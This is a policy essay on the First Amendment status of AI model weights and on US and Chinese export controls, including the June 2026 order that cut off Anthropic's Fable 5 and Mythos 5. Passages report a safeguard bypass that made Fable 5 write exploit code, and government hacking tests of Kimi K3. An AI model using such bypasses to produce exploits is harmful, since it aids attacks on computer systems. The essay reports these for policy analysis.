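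Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which Rozenshtein wrote with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, adds that nobody writes weights either. It defends SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed. The Supreme Court treats conduct as expression when a person intends a particular message and the audience is likely to understand it. Weights, which no human writes or can read, seem to meet neither condition. The bill would have restricted weights because of what they enable, such as help with a biological weapon, and courts have repeatedly upheld that kind of rule even for readable source code.

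Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, reach the same conclusion, calling the release of weights conduct rather than speech.

The point about authorship is the weakest of these. A photographer doesn't choose each pixel, but photographs are speech because somebody chose what to photograph and how. AI developers also make choices that affect the model's output. The point about function is much stronger, because it doesn't depend on how anyone made the weights.

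### The case for protecting them

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, makes the most developed argument on the other side. Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, begins by distinguishing algorithms from data. Algorithms tell a computer what to do, and courts have long let governments restrict some instructions, such as those for making drugs or evading tax. Paradis argues that weights are data, and that in a language model they represent an enormous collection of human writing, which is plainly speech and whose contents developers choose.

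The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that compiling other people's speech is itself expression, even when an algorithm sorts it. Paradis asks at what point turning that speech into weights would remove its protection. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained on MSNBC's, so the choice of data expresses a point of view. He thinks it doesn't matter that people can't read the weights, since they can't read the pits on a compact disc either.

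Weights are technically data, since the instructions are in the inference code, but data can be functional too. Krause likens gun files to navigation charts, which convey information but courts have treated more like a compass than a book. That comparison would fit weights well. However, the chart cases were lawsuits over faulty charts, and making a publisher pay for an error is very different from forbidding publication.

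The comparison with a compact disc is less convincing. A player turns the pits back into the song that the musicians recorded, whereas a model produces sentences that nobody wrote. Paradis admits that models abstract their data far more than ordinary compression does, but says this makes no difference under existing law. His account also fits the models of 2024 better than today's, which learn a good deal through reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer grades. What a model learns from solving a million programming exercises isn't a compilation of anyone's speech. On the other hand, developers now put much more effort into shaping a model's character and opinions, which looks more like making editorial choices than selecting web pages does.

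Other defenders appeal to the rights of the people who use the model. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. He is writing about model outputs, but a ban on weights could also cut people off from those outputs. Rozenshtein accepts this in principle, since the government couldn't ban a video game merely because its object code isn't speech. But he replies that most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. His reply works only while some host offers a comparable model on acceptable terms, and it doesn't help researchers who want to study the weights themselves.

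The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), also sent to the NTIA, argues that the First Amendment limits restrictions on publishing and using open models. In June 2026 the policy writer Dean Ball, whom thezvi quotes, called for test cases and urged his allies to move past the slogan "code is speech". He would stress that these are large *language* models. Moving past the slogan is probably wise, because it invites comparison with source code, which weights barely resemble.

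### Some hard examples

Object code is the nearest thing to weights that courts have considered. *Corley* treated it as speech when programmers exchange it, so Rozenshtein isn't quite right that courts have avoided calling it speech since the district judge did in Bernstein's case. Still, weights are further from ordinary writing than object code is, because object code is translated from a text that somebody wrote and weights are not.

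Under *Corley*, it matters whether a trained person can learn something from the file. In 2024, the Lawfare article about SB 1047 reported that leading experts had needed months just to begin unpacking a medium-sized model. But interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a network do, keeps making some weights more readable. If a researcher published a small network's weights with notes on what each group of them does, a court following *Corley* should treat the publication as speech, because one specialist would be explaining something to another. If the same methods one day worked on a whole frontier model, the argument that nobody can read weights would fail, but the argument about function would still hold. Programmers can read the source code of ransomware, yet Krause notes that laws against distributing it are not automatically unconstitutional.

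A tiny model printed in a paper is an easier case. The 26 weights of the model that separates English from Italian number words illustrate how training works, much as a worked equation would. It is hard to imagine a court letting the government ban them, and nobody would want to, because they can't do any harm. Printing protected PGP partly because people read the book, or at least could have. A judge could easily see a printed frontier model, however, as a way of moving a file. Each two-byte weight takes four characters to print, so a page of 5,000 characters holds 1,250 weights, and a model with 500 billion weights would fill 400 million pages. The volunteers who scanned PGP managed about six pages an hour, so they would need roughly 67 million hours to scan it.

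Scientific data is a harder case. Seismograph readings are as dull to look at as weights, but few people would want the government to control their publication. Rozenshtein answers that scientists use data mainly to describe the world, while people use weights mainly to run a model. The genome of a dangerous virus would test this distinction better than seismograph readings do, because biologists study the sequence, but someone with the right equipment could also use it to make the virus. Paradis limits his argument to language models and would leave a protein-folding model with whatever protection scientific data has. If courts followed him, a biology model might be easier to restrict than a chatbot, which would help a government worried about biological weapons.

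Somebody might also publish weights as a protest, as people did with the AACS key in 2007. Rozenshtein agrees that the First Amendment would then apply, but he thinks the government would usually win under intermediate scrutiny if it wanted to stop the model from spreading rather than to silence the protest. A protester can oppose AI regulation without handing out a working model, and could make the point with a deliberately damaged copy.

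In all these examples the answer depends more on how people use a file than on what the file is, which is also the weakness of the Third Circuit's approach. The same download page serves a researcher who wants to study the weights and many users who just want to run them. A court can sort this out for one plaintiff, but an agency writing a general rule would have to guess in advance how many people will do each. US export rules already avoid some of the difficulty by exempting widely published software, an exemption that a Harvard Law Review blog essay connects with First Amendment values. The exemption helps people who share weights already in circulation more than a developer who wants to publish new ones.

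### Licences before publication

A government that wants to control weights has to act before release, because nobody can recall them afterwards. This pushes it towards restricting publication in advance, the kind of rule that courts distrust most. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not shown that direct, immediate and irreparable damage would follow.

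In 1979, a district court barred a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge reasoned that a nuclear war could destroy the right to free speech along with everything else. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on it. The order failed for reasons familiar from the history of ciphers. The secret was short enough for a newspaper to print, and several people had worked it out.

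Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply these cases to AI. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models, which people write in Python, discuss with colleagues and teach to graduate students. They think it probably doesn't protect weights, which they compare to object code. They believe the Ninth Circuit denied object code protection, but it left the question open. Paradis takes almost the opposite view, giving governments more freedom to restrict algorithms than language models. Mark and Scher's view seems more likely to persuade a court, because it starts from what people use to communicate.

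If they are right, the law most strongly protects AI research, which governments would find hardest to contain anyway. Classifying that research, as Andreessen says Biden officials proposed, would be a classic prior restraint, and the government would need hard evidence of imminent catastrophe to justify it. Restricting weights would be much easier to defend in court, and weights are also easier to control in practice because they are expensive to produce.

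Mark and Scher don't want lawmakers to count on that answer, so they also ask what would happen if weights were speech. They think that a licensing scheme could survive if it had four features:

- clear standards for granting or refusing a licence
- prompt decisions
- review by a court
- a duty on the government to justify each refusal

A scheme that ignored content might not need these. But safety testers often check whether a model will write instructions for a weapon, and a judge could well call that a restriction on content. The government would then face strict scrutiny. It can meet that standard, as it did in 2010, when the Supreme Court let it forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of settling conflicts. Mark and Scher see a parallel in open models that could help such groups. They think the 2010 case would apply well to AI that helps spread biological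 weapons, but that the risk of losing control of an AI may be too abstract for some courts.

Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development. Mark (2025) warns in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, the institute's summary of the paper, that constitutional law is outside its team's expertise and that the analysis is only a starting point.

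More than a year later, on 28 October, Vagle (2026) wrote in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it was still unclear whether weights are speech, and that any scheme for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless. Courts have had few chances to settle the question. According to another Lawfare article, the June 2026 order to Anthropic was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model, and it concerned hosted models. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, describes a case before the Eighth Circuit over a state law that fines companies up to $500,000 each time they let someone use AI to make a nude image of a real person. The case may clarify how far states can regulate AI tools, but it isn't about publishing weights.

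Vagle's advice looks sound, because safeguards could save the whole scheme if weights turn out to be speech and would be a fairly small burden on the government if they don't. Prompt decisions would probably be the hardest safeguard to provide. Open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, so a six-month review could leave a model out of date before anyone was allowed to download it, and a court might treat that delay much like a refusal.

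## Where controls on weights can take hold

A review before publication comes fairly late in a model's life, after someone has obtained the chips, paid for the training run and stored the weights. Hosting and everyday use follow publication. A government can give orders at each of these stages, but to different people, and some orders stay effective much longer than others.

### Chips and training

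Only a few companies make or own the tens of thousands of chips that a frontier training run needs. A government can therefore order chipmakers not to sell to certain countries, and it could make cloud companies report customers who start very large runs. The Biden administration proposed such a rule for foreign customers of American cloud companies. The rule never took effect, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

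The delay formula gives a rough idea of what a chip shortage costs a rival. Suppose export controls leave it with a third of the computing power it would otherwise have used for its final run. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls sixfold a year, the rival gets there about seven months late:

```
ln(3) ÷ ln(6) = 0.61 years
```

A rival with a tenth of the computing power reaches the same point 1.3 years later. The lag lasts only as long as the chip shortage, and the rival can shorten the lag by smuggling chips, renting them abroad or making its own.

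*Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that chip controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) is harsher. It points out that the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed after three years of tightening controls. But the gap might have narrowed faster if Chinese companies had been able to buy all the chips they wanted. The paper's stronger evidence is that when Washington approved limited sales of the H200, a better chip than any China makes, Beijing discouraged its own companies from buying it, to push them towards Chinese chips. Export controls give Washington less influence over China if Beijing has decided to do without American chips.

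### Storage

While the weights sit on the developer's computers, a government has only one company to deal with, or a handful if cloud providers hold copies. It can set minimum security standards, limit which employees may handle the weights and require the company to report break-ins. Judging by the RAND security levels, these measures should stop most criminals but probably not the most capable states.

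Export law may already restrict who handles a model's weights. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers weights the best fit for export law because they are the technology itself. But a rule limited to weights would affect the developer's foreign researchers, including some of the people needed to fix whatever worried the government, while leaving a hosted model's ordinary users unaffected.

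Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70 per cent of the technical staff at leading American AI companies were born abroad, so a ban on foreign nationals would lock out most of the engineers. That probably overstates the problem, because many of those people are now citizens or permanent residents, and the deemed export rule does not apply to them.

### The decision to publish

Publication is the last point at which a single company can keep the weights from spreading. The United States and China have both written rules that are more lenient toward publishing weights than toward sending them privately to one customer.

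The American rule came first. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. It limited exports of advanced chips and created a control category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Gomes notes that the rule exempted models whose weights were public. A developer might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to a foreign company, but not to publish them online.

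The exemption made some sense, because a ban on publishing might have violated the First Amendment and the American companies with the largest models were keeping them closed anyway. An essay for Just Security attributes the exemption partly to the intense backlash against SB 1047, the California safety bill, and argues that export controls on open models would often be circumvented and would reduce American influence. But with the exemption, the rule could prevent only theft and private transfers, and could not stop a developer from publishing a model's weights.

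The Trump administration rescinded the rule after four months, in May 2025, saying it had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The government never enforced it against a model, so there is no record of how well it would have worked.

### What 10^26 misses

The threshold would have aged badly. At a sixfold annual fall, the capability that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 took about a thirtieth as many by December 2026:

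```
10^26 ÷ 6^1.9 = about 3 × 10^24
```

That is roughly the size of DeepSeek-V3's training run. A threefold fall would give about 1.2 × 10^25, and a tenfold fall about 1.3 × 10^24. To keep covering the same capability, officials would have had to lower the threshold every few months without knowing exactly how far.

Kaplan's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train supports the same conclusion. The rule would have missed most models from one of the two or three leading companies, although it might well have covered the largest, Fable and Mythos, if outsiders' guesses about them are right.

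Kimi K3 would probably have escaped control too, even if Moonshot had kept it closed, because its training probably fell short of 10^26 operations. The model uses about 104 billion weights for each token. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, pre-training would have reached 10^26 operations only with 160 trillion tokens of text, more than ten times what DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, but probably not enough to reach the threshold. Distillation weakens compute thresholds further, because a student model can gain a skill from a training run that costs a few thousand dollars and is too small for any threshold to cover.

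A compute threshold still has the advantage that a company knows before starting a training run whether it will cross the line. Tests of what a model can do are a better guide to danger, but they can't be run until the model has been trained. A sensible rule would probably use compute to decide which models need testing and the test results to decide what happens next. The threshold would still have to fall over time, and a company that distilled or adapted someone else's model could stay below it.

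### China's Announcement No. 48

China's commerce and science ministries jointly issued Announcement No. 48 on 16 October 2026 (商务部, 2026). It contains a draft and an order, and only the order is in force.

The draft would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest concern medicine and solar power. The public could comment until 15 November. According to *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news outlet 财新网, the draft would restrict exports of AI models with more than 2 trillion parameters.

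The order has applied since the day of the announcement and will stay in force until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register on a government website before it sells any of the listed technologies abroad, licenses them for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership. This applies even to exports already under way. The company must state who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and for roughly how much money. It does not have to wait for a licence.

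Weights that are already public fall outside the draft. In 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson promised automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technology, granted practically as soon as the company reports the export. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export and need a licence, though approval would be automatic in lower-risk cases, such as when the company uses its own cloud.

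Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights, which puts it over the threshold, but the draft doesn't apply to them because Moonshot published them before October. If Moonshot trained a successor of the same size, it would get an automatic licence to publish the weights, but might have to wait for permission to install them privately for a bank in Singapore.

It is less clear whether a company must already register before publishing new weights. An open licence permits use abroad, which is one of the triggers for registration. But the form is poorly suited to public downloads because it has fields for the recipient's name and country, which the publisher doesn't know.

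Two months before the announcement, Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argued that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not settled how to balance them. Judging by the draft, it still hasn't. The ministry would create a licence for the largest models but grant it automatically to anyone who publishes. Removing the word "automatic" later would be a small change to the text that would let Beijing block the next Kimi at release, though it would not affect copies of the current one.

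A parameter count is also a crude way to choose which models to control. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 each have 671 billion weights, about a third of the 2 trillion limit, and both were very important when they came out. A developer could stay under the limit by training a smaller network for longer. The draft also singles out some dangerous skills. It would ban exports of technology that uses AI to write and mutate malicious code, and restrict technology that uses AI to look for security holes. Officials may find these hard to separate, because a general model that programs well can do both.

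### Eleven days in July

Developers often offer a new model as a hosted service before they publish its weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. In between, on 23 July, British and American government testers published a joint assessment of its hacking skills. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, summarise the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
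|---|---|---|
| Running any code they liked on the target, in 41 browser-engine tasks | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | step 17 | step 28.5 |
| Completed attacks on that network, out of ten | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do, so the comparison overstates what those customers could get from the closed models. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

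A week was enough to get a useful preliminary answer, so a short review before release may be practical. But the British and American governments could only publish their findings. Only the Chinese government could have ordered Moonshot to delay the release, and it would have had to decide whether one successful break-in out of ten attempts was too many.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Governments can act fastest against hosted models, as the United States showed in June. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an Axios report that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic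 to pause the release.

Then the government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic considered the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor.

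On the Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could access either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times (2026). Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

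The order covered only foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. But the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality on the spot, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. The shutdown was this broad partly because of how Anthropic ran its service. A provider that had already verified its customers' identities could have obeyed the order while cutting off far fewer users.

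The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. The restrictions stayed in place for everyone else, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick's letter did not exempt anyone from the licence requirement for Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again the next day, after nearly three weeks.

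In return, Anthropic added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the filter also blocks a larger number of harmless programming requests. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models for testing, and quicker reports of ways round its safeguards.

OpenAI avoided a public order of this kind. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5. DW reports that OpenAI had been asked to limit the release. The letter to Anthropic had presumably made companies more willing to comply with such requests.

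### Whether access is an export

The order worked before any court had considered whether it was legal. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public comment. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

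The legal difficulty is that a user of a hosted model receives answers but never sees the weights. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this counts as releasing the technology. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and has said that a merely theoretical chance of access to a technology is not a release. Also, the rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from particular countries, but his order applied equally to people outside that group, such as a Canadian schoolteacher.

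The department could reply that distillation lets users extract some of a model's abilities, so access amounts to a partial release. This is a reasonable description of what happens, but according to the essay it is a weak legal argument, because engineers can also work backwards from a program's object code to its source code, and the deemed export rule still leaves object code out.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. The bill had not become law by mid-June. Rozenshtein reads it as a sign that existing law doesn't clearly cover such use. He also wants Congress to create a licensing system for frontier models, with standards and a defined procedure. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but says this letter met none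 of the conditions for doing so fairly.

Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the government withdrew the controls a week later. Anthropic complied with the controls before disputing them. A company with less to lose might go to court, so the controls took effect quickly in June 2026 partly because they targeted Anthropic.

Under China's draft, by contrast, offering a restricted model to foreigners through an API, an app or a website would not count as exporting it, the ministry spokesperson said. The draft would regulate where the weights go, whereas the United States tried to regulate who may use the model. The Chinese approach fits the ordinary meaning of "export" better, but it does not restrict distillation.

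### What the shutdown achieved

Critics think the order mostly hurt the government that issued it. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the reversal showed how hard it was to maintain the restriction while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. Anthropic's tests support this, but only for Amazon's technique. Every model the company tried, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, which makes the result easier to check.

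This doesn't mean that open models could do everything Mythos 5 could. The July assessment found a large gap between the best closed models and Kimi K3, which was newer and stronger than K2.7. If someone had found a way to unlock all of Fable 5's hacking skills, switching it off would have kept people from using skills that few other models had. The order was probably a poor response to this bypass, but it showed that the government could respond quickly to a worse one.

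That scarcity is temporary. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. An order against a hosted model therefore delays wide access to similar hacking ability by roughly half a year, about as long as Anthropic's own restriction of Mythos Preview does.

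Graylin and Rosenwasser stress the damage to trust. The day after the shutdown, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model and advertised access without borders. A day later, the city of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, and a Japanese company promoted its product as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that Chinese open-weight models made up less than 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in late 2024, and about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026.

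The order can't have caused most of this. Zhipu must have trained GLM-5.2 well before 12 June, and Rio can hardly have built its model in two days. The growth on OpenRouter took place over about a year and a half, nearly all of it before the order, and low prices explain much of it. The order did give sellers of open models a strong selling point, but somebody would have to compare customers' choices in the weeks before and after to find out how many switched because of it.

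Still, the worry behind the argument is reasonable. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. A hospital or bank that has lost access this way has good reason to keep a copy of a model that nobody can switch off. Each use of the power to cut off access makes open weights more attractive to people who did nothing wrong, which makes the next use a little less effective.

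### Hosting and use after release

Once weights are public, the developer can no longer withhold them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only if they target the right chokepoints. The most promising are the companies between the model file and its users. A government can order cloud companies not to run a model and download sites not to carry it, forbid businesses to use it, and refuse to buy products that contain it.

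Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, has argued that a state could do this. Most people who use a model as large as Kimi K3 do so through a hosting company, which has an address, a bank account and lawyers. The OpenRouter figures support his argument. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite them as evidence that denying technology to rivals has failed, but the figures also show how much of the demand for Chinese models passes through a single company, which would have to obey a court.

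Dario Amodei objects that malicious users are not law-abiding companies. A criminal group can download the weights from a foreign site and rent a server abroad, so a rule that stopped American banks from using Kimi would hardly affect it. Such a rule would also take useful tools away from defenders, such as the GLM 5.2 model that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in.

They are both right, but about different aims. A ban on hosting and business use should work well to keep American business from depending on Chinese models, or to deny Moonshot customers, because the people it targets are the ones who obey. The old export rules for encryption worked the same way. But as a way to stop somebody from building a weapon, the ban misses nearly everyone it should catch. It might deter a careless amateur who depends on a convenient website, which is worth something, but a government should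 not count on much more.

Purchasing rules need the least new law, since nobody has a right to a government contract. The Pentagon used a related power in 2026 when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein called the designation legally dubious, but a federal appeals court upheld it in September. Purchasing rules have limited reach, however, and ordinary customers could still use Claude after the designation.

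Any ban would also have to define what counts as a Chinese model. Cognition's SWE-2 is an American product made by further training Kimi K3. Singapore's national model builds on Qwen, as does K2-Think from the United Arab Emirates. If the ban covered descendants like these, it would affect American companies and friendly governments. If it didn't, a company could train the banned model a little further and rename it. Inspectors with both sets of weights could often spot a close relative, but this would be much harder for someone who could see only the models' answers.

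*Where the Weight Lies* (2026), a November article in Lawfare, examines whether a ban on open-weight models could be implemented and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* raises the same concern about sovereignty. For a country without a frontier developer, open-weight models are often the only strong ones it can run under its own control. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend them as one protection against a repeat of June 2026, but warn that this protection is more exposed to politics than people assume. China could stop publishing models, and the United States could punish those who use the Chinese models already published.

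Hedlin would rather the United States develop its own safer open-weight models. That would give honest businesses an alternative to Chinese models and make a ban less painful. It wouldn't stop anyone from misusing the models already in circulation.

### Punishing the developer

The US government could also act against the companies that publish the weights. Sharma reported in September that it was considering adding Moonshot to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. Officials were also weighing legal liability for companies that host Chinese models, and had not ruled out sanctions.

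One argument for such penalties is that Moonshot and others distilled American models. A listing could cut a company off from American chips, software and cloud services, and sanctions could frighten away foreign banks and customers. Neither would remove what a student model has already learned. At most, they could deter the company from distilling again, provided it believes it will be caught. A government that wanted other countries to join in would also have to publish more of the evidence, most of which the American companies hold.

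The threat of sanctions also weakens as Chinese companies learn to manage without American suppliers, because a company that relies on Chinese chips and Chinese customers has little to lose compared with one that sells abroad and hopes to raise money from foreign investors. Sanctions could even give a company that has lost its paying foreign customers a reason to publish more weights, since free weights are one of the few products it can still get to them.

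The table lists the control points in the order a model reaches them. The durations are rough and depend on open models staying about as far behind as they were in 2026.

| Control point | Who receives the order | Possible orders | What escapes | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and training | Chipmakers, data-centre owners, cloud companies | Refuse sales; report or limit large runs | Smuggled, rented and home-made chips; runs below the threshold; distillation | Months to a year or two for each capability, while the shortage continues |
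| Storage | The developer and its cloud providers | Guard the weights; limit who handles them; report break-ins | Theft by the most capable states; insiders | Until the first copy gets out |
| Decision to publish | The developer | Submit to tests; delay or cancel publication | Developers in other countries; weights already public | Until someone else publishes an equal, about four to seven months for hacking skills |
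| Hosted access | The provider | Cut off some users or all of them | Answers already collected; similar models elsewhere | Begins within hours; ends when the order does or when an open model catches up |
| Hosting and use after release | Cloud companies, download sites, businesses, public agencies | Stop hosting, using or buying the model | Private copies; foreign hosts; renamed descendants; criminals | As long as the law stands for companies that obey; hardly at all for determined users |
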